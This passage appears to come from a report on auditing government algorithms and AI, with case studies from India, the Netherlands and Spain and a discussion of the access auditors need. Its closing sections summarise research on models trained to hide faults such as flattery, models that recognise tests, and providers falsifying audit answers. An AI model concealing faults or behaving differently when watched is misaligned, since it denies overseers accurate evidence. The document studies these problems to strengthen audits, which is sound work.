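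Penalties could deter retaliation if officials expected to face them, but judging by the record in Maharashtra, they have little reason to. The final grievance rules also omit two provisions of the May draft, one penalising officials who delay and one for filing a police report over financial irregularities. Andhra Pradesh's threat to suspend officials who withheld records worked, but it was easy to enforce because anyone could see whether the records had arrived. It is much harder to prove that an official refused someone work in retaliation.

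Another approach is to make an attack pointless. In 2011, India's Central Information Commission, which hears disputes over information requests, resolved that if someone attacked a requester, it would order the department to publish the information the requester had asked for. Pande cites one murder case in Maharashtra in which this happened. After Shetty's death, activists in Pune tried something similar by setting up a website where people could upload sensitive documents, so that no one person would hold the only copy. The Week reports that the site eventually stopped. Neither measure has been used in enough cases to show that it reduces attacks, but both address the motive. An audit unit could copy them cheaply by storing each statement outside the district the same day it takes the statement.

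Anonymity has drawbacks, partly because publicity may protect witnesses. Dey argues that people who could have used violence against MKSS were unable to face villagers once the records were public. Kidambi, writing in BehanBox, recalls hearings in informal settlements abroad where people had warned of trouble but the discussions, though heated, were peaceful. Both are organisers describing their own work, and hearings that frightened people away would produce fewer such accounts. An accused clerk also deserves to know enough about a complaint to answer it, and may not if the witness is anonymous.

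Auditors can reduce the conflict by separating what the records can prove from what only a witness can prove. If the card register shows that the office cancelled forty cards as duplicates in one afternoon, an auditor can read that out without naming anyone. If a labourer says the clerk demanded a bribe, the case may depend on her word, and she should decide during the home visit whether to testify publicly. The widow whom the software marked dead has less choice, because somebody has to confirm in person that she is alive. An official from outside the pension office could do that at her home.

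## What have outside audits of government AI found?

Outside auditors have found that government software cancelled a family's food rations over a car the family never owned, and sent fraud inspectors disproportionately to students from ethnic minorities. Journalists, researchers and non-profits ran most of these audits, and none was a statutory social audit. They usually examined systems they already suspected, or the few that officials would let them see, so their results don't show how common such faults are.

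### Rations, pensions and attendance in India

Telangana's Samagra Vedika software makes the same kind of mistake that led to Kamla losing her work card. It matches records from several government departments, and the state has used it to find families too well off for subsidised food. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, investigated it with Al Jazeera in 2024, starting with people who had lost their rations. One was Bismillah Bee, whose husband pulled a rickshaw. The software had wrongly matched him to a car owner with a similar name.

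Anyone on her street could have confirmed that the family had no car, but the journalists needed official figures to find out how many other families had the same problem. Telangana cancelled about 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, though not all because of the software. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancellations. After processing 205,734 applications, officials had found 15,471 households (7.5 per cent) eligible after all.

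This figure is not the software's error rate, because families who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply, which would raise it. It also leaves out wrongly excluded families who never heard of the recheck. Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit the software from outside but could not get enough access to measure its errors.

The Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* describes a family database in Haryana that marked living people as dead and cut off their benefits. It also describes the app that recorded attendance in the rural employment programme under the old law. Workers had to upload two location-stamped photographs a day and could lose their pay if they missed one upload. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India filed an information request asking whether officials had tested the app first. They answered no, and months later a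 trial at a single site appeared.

Nikhil Dey's figure of two million people in Rajasthan who lost pensions after biometric checks is harder to interpret, because he gave no breakdown. It could include people who had died, people who never went for the check and people whose fingerprints the scanner rejected. Auditors could tell these groups apart by visiting a random sample. If they looked for 400 of these pensioners and found 100 alive and eligible, they could estimate that 25 per cent of the stoppages were wrong, give or take about four percentage points. That would be roughly half a million people.

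### Student grants in the Netherlands

The audit with the best data examined a very simple system. Dutch students who live away from their parents can get an extra grant, and some claimed it while still living with them. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency, DUO, gave every recipient a risk score based on their type of course, their age and their distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents scored higher. Staff worked down the list of scores to choose whom to visit at home. The scores worked like those that more complex software produces, although they involved no machine learning.

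These criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Yet Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024) found no sign that anyone outside DUO, including members of parliament, government auditors, journalists, lawyers and civil society groups, had warned it of possible discrimination. In 2019, DUO had checked whether the score used ethnicity directly, which it did not. Nobody seems to have asked whether the three criteria singled out an ethnic group indirectly.

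The first warning came in 2023, when journalists asked lawyers who defended students against DUO about their clients and learned that 367 out of 376 had a migration background, meaning that they or a parent was born abroad. DUO then commissioned Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, to investigate. The agency supplied the data and documents, and Algorithm Audit could not check whether it had received everything.

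Its first report could not measure ethnic bias at all, because the national statistics office had not yet supplied figures on students' origins. When the office released totals for groups of students, without identifying anyone, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compared students of non-European background with students of Dutch origin. In 2014, the former were:

- 2.0 times as likely to get a high risk score
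- 6.2 times as likely to be on the list that staff picked for home visits
- 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

Staff therefore made the bias considerably worse. Even among students with high scores, those of non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked for a check. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials, but suggested that their instructions may have contributed to the bias. For instance, staff did not visit student houses but looked for students registered with relatives, so a student who lodged with her aunt would attract more suspicion than one who shared a house with classmates.

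An audit of DUO's appeals alone would have missed this, because DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's background. But students of non-European background made up 79 to 85 per cent of those who objected.

The checks also caught people who broke the rules. In 2014, DUO found misuse in 38.9 per cent of the cases it selected, compared with 3.6 per cent in a random sample. But the random samples did not consistently support using age or type of course to select cases, and only certain distances were clearly linked to misuse. The samples were also too small to show whether students of non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO found more misuse among these students partly because it checked them more.

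In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the bias without any data on origin. Their program starts with all the students in one group, then repeatedly splits the group whose risk labels vary most in two, keeping students with similar courses, ages and distances together. They formed the groups from 80 per cent of the data and used the rest to check that the differences between groups were not due to chance.

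The program sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups. DUO's score labelled 50 per cent of the first group high risk, compared with 19 per cent and 3 per cent of the other two. Holstege and colleagues brought in the official statistics on origin only after this step. They estimated that 41 per cent of the first group had a non-European background, compared with 17 and 10 per cent of the others.

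The method is useful where privacy law keeps ethnic data from auditors, but people still have to interpret its output. The program's output showed that DUO was suspicious of vocational students who lived near their parents, which was already clear from the published criteria. To interpret that finding, someone also had to know or suspect which communities those students came from. Residents often have this knowledge, which a visiting statistician may lack.

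The government apologised in 2024 and decided to reverse every penalty that had followed from the targeted checks. The education minister accepted that the state was liable for the harm in an April 2026 letter to parliament, *Studiefinanciering* (Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026). About 10,000 former students who lost money will be offered €2,000 plus interest, or can ask for an individual assessment. About 12,000 others who had a home visit but no penalty will be offered €500. The minister expects compensation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to continue until 2030. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some former students doubt that it can do so objectively.

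Some of the money will go to people who did cheat, because the government now treats all the evidence from these checks as unlawfully obtained. A state commission on discrimination wants agencies to stop this kind of profiling and check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random checks would find about a tenth as much misuse per visit, going by DUO's own figures. The commission replies that random checks are easier to explain and carry less risk of an expensive clean-up later. DUO is developing a new system, and the minister has promised an independent review before anyone uses it.

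### Rotterdam's welfare scores

DUO commissioned its own audit, but journalists had to fight for access to Rotterdam's system. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank welfare recipients by how likely they were to have broken the rules. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Inspectors could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

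Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, sent more than 100 information requests to authorities in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model, after about a year of negotiation. The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising it instead. The journalists then found that Rotterdam had mistakenly included the real records, without names, in the code behind the charts.

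Lighthouse Reports had the model and the data, so it could measure how each piece of information affected people's scores, which it could not have done through interviews. To test the effect of gender, for example, it made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Everything else about each person stayed the same, so any difference came from gender. The journalists ran the same kind of test for all 315 pieces of information that the model used. Women, parents, young people, and people who had money problems or spoke poor Dutch were among those who scored higher.

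Interviews still helped the journalists decide what to test. They spoke to more than a dozen people whom the city had investigated, and used their accounts to build typical profiles, such as a mother struggling with money. The interviewees could describe the investigation, but they did not know how the software had scored them.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50 per cent better than picking people at random. If 100 random checks found 20 problems, 100 checks chosen by the model would find about 30. The city had written a program to test for bias, but confirmed that nobody had used it. Lighthouse Reports could not calculate how often the model was wrong about each group, because the city did not release the results of its investigations by group. Women's higher scores would be easier to defend if women had broken the rules more often, but the available data did not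 show whether they had.

Rotterdam had already suspended the system in 2021, so the audit did not stop it. Government-backed auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the software had flagged them, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that the public got a full picture of how the model worked only in 2023, six years after the city started using it.

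### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information, not including gender or ethnicity, to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. A citizens' council advised on the model's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied at once.

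Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' data, so the journalists designed the tests and city staff ran them. The staff returned only totals, such as how many women the model had flagged correctly and incorrectly. The journalists therefore had to trust the city not to alter the results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

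For the original model, the totals gave contradictory answers about who was worse off:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose application was fine | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

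The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would bear the same share of needless investigations.

Equalising one measure of fairness can widen the gap in another. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10 out of 100 people in each of two groups, and correctly flags 30 in the first group and 10 in the second. Then 25 per cent of the flags in the first group are mistakes, compared with 50 per cent in the second. If w is the share of a group wrongly flagged and r the share correctly flagged, the proportion of flags that are mistakes is w/(w + r). When w is the same for both groups, this proportion is the same only if r is too. If one group has more faulty applications, the software would have to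 miss more of them to keep r equal. Choosing between the measures therefore requires a judgment about which kind of unfairness matters more.

Amsterdam adjusted the weight of past cases in the training data, and in tests on old applications most of the bias against migrants disappeared. But when the city tried the model on real applicants in the summer of 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. That mismatch probably explains some of the extra investigations, but not why the bias reversed. The city shelved the project that November.

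The citizens' council and the applicants could not have foreseen this result, which appeared only when someone counted the errors for each group in a live trial. Amsterdam did this before committing to the model, whereas DUO had used its score for over a decade before anyone made a similar count.

### Audits without official help in Spain

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence is likely to be attacked again. An officer enters her answers to a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level helps determine how much protection she gets. The Interior Ministry did not give outside auditors access to the system, so in 2022 Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived such violence. They interviewed 31 women whom VioGén had assessed, consulted lawyers and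 analysed public statistics.

About 80 per cent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Officers were allowed to raise the level the software assigned, but left it unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases. This makes the problems with the questionnaire more serious, because if a woman in shock misunderstands a question, the software will base the level on her mistaken answer and the officer will probably leave it unchanged.

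The 31 women interviewed could explain how an error got into the system, which statistics could not, but women in touch with a survivors' network cannot represent everyone VioGén has assessed. Interviews are much weaker evidence on the worst errors, because women killed after receiving a low score cannot be interviewed. In 2024, The New York Times reported that a judicial review had examined 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and that the software had rated 55 of them as at negligible or low risk. These figures don't establish how well the score predicts violence, since most of the women assessed are at the lower levels. An auditor would also need to know how many women at each level were attacked again. The ministry introduced a new version without the lowest risk level in January 2025, but it is unclear how much the audit contributed.

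Eticas used a similar method in 2024 to audit RisCanvi, a tool Catalonia's prisons use to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend. It interviewed prisoners, former prisoners, lawyers and prison staff, and analysed public data on people who had left prison. Many prisoners did not know about the tool, even though it could affect their release, and some staff who used it did not trust it or understand how it weighted its factors. Eticas concluded that the scores might be neither fair nor reliable. But without the formula and the full records, an outsider can't easily tell whether the problem is a bad formula or staff filling in the forms inconsistently.

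### What residents can and cannot notice

Residents can expose a false record more easily than a biased score, and the audits suggest how much additional evidence it takes to prove each.

| Fault | What the people affected could notice | What else auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Telangana: rickshaw puller matched to a car owner | The family had lost its rations and had no car | The matched record, to explain the mistake, and official totals, to find how many others it affected |
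| VioGén: flawed questionnaire answers | They had been too upset to answer well, or had misunderstood | Later attacks at each risk level, to measure the effect |
| DUO: too many checks on minority students | Lawyers saw who their clients were | Statistics on the origins of all grant recipients |
| Rotterdam: higher scores for women and parents | Inspectors had come to their homes | The model and thousands of records |
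| Amsterdam: bias reversed after a correction | Nothing, beyond their own investigation | Error counts for each group in a live trial |

The DUO case is the most encouraging for social audits because the lawyers could see a pattern once enough individual cases were in one place, even without access to the algorithm. But their figure of 98 per cent could not prove bias without a comparison. Students with a migration background might have been more likely to go to those lawyers, or might have made up most of the grant's recipients. The estimates by Holstege and colleagues imply, however, that students of non-European background were only about a fifth of those with a risk score.

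A village hearing would usually have fewer cases than the lawyers did. If inspectors had visited three students in one town, all from migrant families, their neighbours might have suspected discrimination but could not have ruled out chance. An audit unit that recorded the same few facts about each case in 500 villages could find such a pattern. It would still need to know about the people the software did not flag, who have no reason to come to a hearing.

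Testimony can also point to the wrong cause. A Dutch student might reasonably have blamed a racist inspector when the scoring rules and staff instructions probably mattered more. Auditors shouldn't discount her account of the visit for that reason, but they should check her explanation separately.

### How well do members of the public judge AI systems?

Some researchers have asked people with no technical training to act as auditors. For *Beyond Bias Detection* (2026), Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues recruited 110 people online to judge descriptions of 13 government decision systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. Each participant assessed up to three, rating how risky a mistake would be and naming the groups it might harm. The systems were scenarios based on real uses of AI, so nobody examined actual records or outputs.

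The participants distinguished sensibly between systems, rating mistakes in detecting immigration fraud as riskier than mistakes in managing renewable energy (averages of 4.3 and 3.2 on a five-point scale). In 81.5 per cent of responses, they named at least one group that the researchers also considered at risk, but on average they found only 51.6 per cent of the groups on the researchers' list. Their ratings followed the researchers' view of how serious each system was only loosely, rising 0.14 points for each one-point increase in seriousness.

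Panel members identified over 86 per cent of the cases where the researchers expected possible harm to racial minorities, but only 50 per cent for gender, 43 per cent for age and 29 per cent for parents. Rotterdam's model gave higher scores to women, young people and parents, so a similar panel might have missed much of what the journalists found. Jackson and colleagues suggest a checklist of groups to consider, which would be a simple remedy.

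Some of the answers were inconsistent. Ninety per cent of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet almost half agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider needs or well-being. Around four in ten must have agreed with both, unless many people skipped a question. Jackson and colleagues think the phrase "main goals" may have been unclear. Participants also did not always want a system's designers to prioritise the groups they thought it would harm, but these differences were small and could be due to chance.

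The study probably overstates how well the public can audit AI in some ways and understates it in others. Participants had to pass a short test on AI bias, and they saw a worked example by a fictional social worker who cared about disadvantaged groups, which may have prompted similar answers. The researchers judged the answers against their own opinion, not against harm that had actually occurred. On the other hand, the participants worked alone and had no personal experience of the systems, whereas a pensioner at a village hearing knows what happened to her and can hear whether it happened to others.

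Local knowledge may matter most for checking assistants built on language models, because their errors can sound plausible to people without it. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i about AI that misrepresents Hawaiian culture. Their example is ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook, which mentioned his death in the islands but left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. Every statement in such an answer can be true, so a checker from elsewhere might pass it. The educators wanted tools that would trace where an answer came from and whose version of events it gave. Zhao and colleagues note that teachers often lack the time and training to check AI systematically, so they would need to be given both.

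## What access to the AI system would auditors need?

Kamla's village could probably establish in one meeting that her work card was not a duplicate. To learn why the software marked it as a duplicate, and how many other cards it got wrong, auditors would need records and tests that no village has. They could ask for roughly seven kinds of access, which the table lists from easiest to hardest to grant. Query access lets auditors submit chosen inputs and see the outputs. Weights are the numbers a machine-learning model learns from its training data.

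| Access | What it could show about Kamla's card | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI was used | Software marked the card before an official cancelled it | Why, and whether it was wrong |
| Her own decision log | Which other card the software compared with hers, and how closely they matched | Whether other people had the same problem |
| All decision logs for an area | How many cards the software marked, and what officials did next | Which marks were wrong, until someone visits the households |
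| Rules, cut-offs and training documents | How close a match the designers required, and what data they used | Whether the software in use follows the documents |
| Query access | Whether a small change in her details would have saved the card | How often such details occur in real records |
| Data with group labels | Whether wrongful flags fall mostly on one caste, or on women | What causes the difference |
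| Code and weights | The exact steps from her details to the output | What officials did with the output |

These levels of access are only roughly ordered, because a higher level does not include the lower ones. An engineer with the full code but without the logs could explain how the software compares two cards, but could not tell which card it compared with Kamla's last autumn.

Even the lowest level of access would have helped the widow whose pension stopped. If a letter had explained that software had matched her name with an entry in the register of deaths, she would have known what to dispute. Reading the code can also help, even when the software is simple. If a programmer tried to allow for spelling mistakes by ignoring vowels, the software would treat Kamla, Kamala and Komal as the same name. An auditor could spot this in minutes by reading the code, but might need days to guess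 it with only query access.

People can sometimes get their own records without waiting for an auditor. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes how Europeans can each request the data that a company or government holds about them and give it to an auditor to combine. Sixty labourers who pooled their logs might discover that the software had matched all of them on name alone. But volunteers are not a random sample, so their logs would not show how common the mistake was.

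Often no single office can grant all this access. A ministry might hold the card register, a contractor the matching software, and the block office the record of who cancelled the card. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of how the parts of AI systems work together, and finds that nearly 75 per cent took an internal approach, with limited access to data and models. Companies often object that outside access would expose their trade secrets. According to the review, other industries have trade secrets too, yet regulators of medical devices still get full access.

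### What random samples would reveal

Suppose a district has 10,000 households with work cards, and software flags 500 of them as ineligible, 200 of them (40 per cent) wrongfully. A village of 500 households would have about 25 flags, 10 of them wrongful. Those ten families could complain at a meeting, but they could not tell whether the whole district had the problem or a local clerk had mistyped a page of the register. By chance alone, a similar village might have five wrongful flags or fifteen.

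With the logs for the whole district, auditors could pick 100 of the 500 flags at random and visit only those households. They would find about 40 wrongful flags. The usual margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 10 percentage points here, so the auditors could report that between 30 and 50 per cent of the district's flags were wrongful.

Complaints would give a worse estimate even if there were more of them. If 150 of the 200 wrongly flagged households complained, along with 30 of the 300 that the software had flagged correctly, 83 per cent of the complaints would be justified, although only 40 per cent of the flagged households had been wrongly flagged.

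The logs could also expose a bias that nobody in the district has noticed. Suppose 2,000 of the households belong to a minority and receive 90 of the wrongful flags, while the other 8,000 receive 110. Most of the wrongly flagged households are in the majority, so complaints alone might make the minority seem less affected. But minority households are wrongly flagged at more than three times the rate of the others, 4.5 per cent compared with 1.4 per cent. The disparity could be hard to see in a single village, where the ten wrongly flagged households might be split evenly between the two groups.

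To calculate these rates, auditors need to know which group each wrongly flagged household belongs to and the total number of households in each group. The sample of 100 flags would then probably be enough to reveal the difference. It would contain about 18 wrongful flags from the minority and 22 from the majority. Allowing for chance, this puts the minority's rate between 2.6 and 6.4 per cent and the majority's between 0.9 and 1.9 per cent.

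Official data often lack such group labels, but community organisations may be able to supply them. Galdon-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, wanted to test whether ride-hailing apps treated Roma neighbourhoods in Spain worse, but official records of where Roma people lived were too poor to use. A Roma organisation provided its own data on the settlements.

Missed cases are harder to find because the household has no reason to complain. Auditors have to visit a random sample of the 9,500 households that the software did not flag. Suppose 190 of these, or 2 per cent, are in fact ineligible. A sample of 100 would find about two of them, which is too few to estimate the rate. A sample of 1,000 would find about 20, which would put the rate between 1.1 and 2.9 per cent. The auditors could then estimate that the software flags 300 of the district's 490 ineligible households, or 61 per cent. Few people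 would answer honestly if they could lose their card as a result, so the auditors might have to promise to report only the total.

Auditors who check only flagged records won't see the cases the system missed, which may be the more damaging errors. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an audit of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by a language model found 62 misses and 8 false positives. The misses accounted for an estimated 91 per cent of the resulting bias, with a wide 90 per cent interval of 58 to 99. But in one of the paper's artificial datasets, where the errors were random, misses caused only 12 per cent of the bias. Auditors therefore need to check both flagged and unflagged records to know which kind of error causes more of the bias.

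### What the logs must record

Kamla's log should contain the two entries that the software compared, the score it gave the pair, the cut-off, the software version, the date of the register it used, and what the official did next. Many organisations keep no log like this. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list poor logging and incomplete documentation among the main obstacles to auditing AI. They attribute these gaps partly to busy developers who treat documentation as optional.

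*Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the group that includes many welfare systems. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show at least when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Kamla would want almost the same details about welfare software, but the article does not require them.

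ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on AI system logging, may fill part of the gap. It had reached its final draft by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes it as a common set of requirements for recording events, with a shared model of what information to record.

Agencies also need to keep the logs until the audit unit has closed the case. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which would be too short for a social audit held every six months. Suppose software marked a card on 2 March 2027, the day after a village's audit meeting. The next meeting would fall around 1 September, and the agency could delete the log on 2 September. Under India's draft rules, the audit unit would then have until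 April 2028 to close the case, so the log should last at least thirteen months.

The log should record the software's output and the official's decision separately, because either could cause an error. Suppose the software in the invented district first flagged 560 households, and officials reviewed the list and released 60. If 57 of those 60 belonged to the majority, the officials would have introduced or worsened a bias, as staff did with Dutch student grants. An auditor who saw only the final list of 500 would blame the software for all of the bias. Officials may also add people whom the software never flagged, so the log should include those decisions too.

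The times in the log are also useful, because an official who confirmed forty cancellations in ten minutes can hardly have read the files. With enough records, auditors can follow people through every stage of a decision. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) did this for a public employment agency, using five years of real decisions to examine where in the recruitment process different groups fared worse.

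### Changing one detail and replaying old cases

Logs record only what happened to real people. To find out what would have happened if one fact had been different, auditors can submit paired queries, which are identical except for one detail, as Lighthouse Reports did with gender in Rotterdam. For Kamla, an auditor could submit her details once as they stood and once with her father's name added. If the software marks only the first file as a duplicate, the missing name was the cause. The auditor could also change her year of birth one year at a time to work out how close a match the software requires.

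Paired queries can miss discrimination that works through other details. If the software doesn't use caste, changing the caste on a file won't change the result, even if the software penalises a surname or a hamlet that belongs almost entirely to one caste. The Dutch student finance agency's own check missed the bias in its score for the same reason. Auditors should therefore also check error rates for each group.

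In a replay, auditors rerun an old case on the version of the software that made the original decision, with the data it used at the time. If the output matches the log, the log is probably reliable. If it doesn't, somebody may have changed the software, the data or the log since then, and the agency has to explain the difference. Replays work only if the vendor keeps its old versions and the agency keeps dated copies of its registers.

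Replays can also test a remedy before anyone adopts it. The auditors could rerun all 500 flags with a rule that the father's name must match too. Suppose this removes 150 of the 200 wrongful flags but also 20 of the 300 correct ones. The village could then ask for a specific change, knowing how many correct flags would be lost. The auditors would also have to run the new rule on the unflagged households, in case it created new mistakes there.

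### Is query access enough?

In 2024, researchers disagreed about how much auditors could learn from queries alone. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that queries were not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with only query access cannot examine a system's parts separately, and her results depend on which inputs she thinks to try. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see a model's inner workings, data and documentation.

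Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs to the system and see its outputs. With this access, auditors can attribute what they find to the system itself, the vendor doesn't have to reveal its code, and the same test can work on very different software. But Cen and Alur acknowledge that auditors cannot learn from queries what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

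Research since then has supported both sides. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor gets a biased estimate from queries if her test cases don't resemble the real population. Suppose software wrongly flags 10 per cent of people with very common names and 1 per cent of everyone else. If half of the auditor's test files have common names but only a fifth of the real population does, she will find an error rate of 5.5 per cent when the true rate is 2.8 per cent. The logs for the area would give her the right proportions.

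Companies can also cheat if they know what the auditors are asking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked which searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The paper also calculates that in a test of 400 cases, half from each of two groups, a provider can hide a one-percentage-point gap between the groups by falsifying only two answers.

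An auditor can catch falsified answers if she already knows the system's true answers to some of the test cases. If the provider falsifies m of n answers and can't tell which k cases she knows, her chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. With two false answers out of 400 and 20 known cases, the chance is only about 10 per cent. With 40 false answers, it is 88 per cent. Godinot and colleagues therefore make the provider answer a much larger set of cases without learning which ones the auditor will use, so that it has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. Social auditors could collect known cases easily, because the people they visit have already received real decisions. If the vendor's test system clears Kamla's card when the original system marked it as a duplicate, the auditors can ask the vendor to explain the difference.

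The best recent evidence for queries comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to have faults, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit them. An AI agent then tried to identify each fault. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat, and 58 per cent with a tool that automatically tried many varied prompts. Tools that examined the models' inner workings did worse overall than the prompting tool, although they helped with some models.

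A public chat window may still not be enough, because the most successful tool bypassed the usual chat format, which a department's website would not normally allow. A contract that promises auditors query access should therefore specify direct access to the model, with enough queries to run large tests. The agent also ran on a fairly small model, and a better investigator might have learned more from the inner workings.

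Auditors who can already query software that matches records or scores claimants would probably gain more from its logs and dated versions than from its weights. They need the logs and versions to find out which real people the software affected, which they could not learn from the weights.

### Assistants that answer in ordinary language

An assistant built on a language model may answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that the model's calculations can also vary with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. If an assistant gets the pension age wrong one time in ten, an auditor who asks five times has a 59 per cent chance of getting only correct answers (0.9⁵). She would have to ask 29 times for a 95 per cent chance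 of seeing the mistake.

Providers may also change a model without telling anyone. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 online model services for more than four months, sending each a tiny request every hour and recording the probabilities it gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes. Their test costs about 14 cents a year for each service, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 exam questions every hour. It works only if the provider releases the probabilities, and fewer than a quarter of the services they could reach did so. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Still, a department could require the provider to release the probabilities as part of its contract, and rerun its own tests whenever they shift.

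The model is only one part of the assistant. The department or its contractor gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, and may connect it to documents where it looks up the rules. If the assistant wrongly told a 62-year-old woman that the pension starts at 65, it may have retrieved an old circular, and a better model would probably repeat the mistake. An auditor can find the cause only if the log includes the instructions and the retrieved text along with the question and answer.

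According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors may need access to system prompts, version histories, and the rules that decide which of several models handles a query. Even a small change to the instructions in a system prompt can affect every user at once. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran on altered instructions. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

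Tests in English may miss mistakes that villagers hear in their own language. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2026), in *Inspect India Evals*, published a set of tests that covers sixteen languages, caste bias and questions about the national identity system. It sensibly counts refusing to answer a harmless question about enrolment as a failure, since that can also keep people from a benefit. The first results come from only five samples per test, which probably explains why one model scored 0 per cent in English and 60 per cent in Gujarati. The ministry calls the numbers indicative and recommends at least 50 samples per task.

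Translated exam questions are also a poor substitute for the questions people actually ask. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Lalani and colleagues (2025) worked with Indian community organisations on tests for health chatbots. Community members helped decide what to ask and how to score the answers. An audit unit could develop tests about pensions and work cards in the same way.

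Many villagers will speak to an assistant instead of typing, which adds another source of error. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) tested software that turns farmers' spoken questions into text. Another AI model rated the transcripts and found that, even with the best system for each language, 18 per cent were unusable in Hindi, 12 per cent in Telugu and 22 per cent in Odia. Auditors who typed their test questions would miss these failures.

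Another problem is that some models can tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from both. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model in each company's range did best, so current models may do better still. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently when they do. But an assistant might conceivably answer an auditor's tidy list of questions more carefully than a farmer's rambling question.

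Logs of real conversations therefore deserve more weight than test results. Auditors can also use them to check a new version before its launch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The models seemed to classify the conversation as a test about as rarely as in normal use.

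Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change in 84 per cent of cases where a type of misbehaviour later became at least 1.5 times more or less common. For banned content, they were right in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers no other kind of misbehaviour. The method can still fail badly, and one kind of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted. A weaker version that used public chat data was still informative, so outsiders could try it without a company's private logs.

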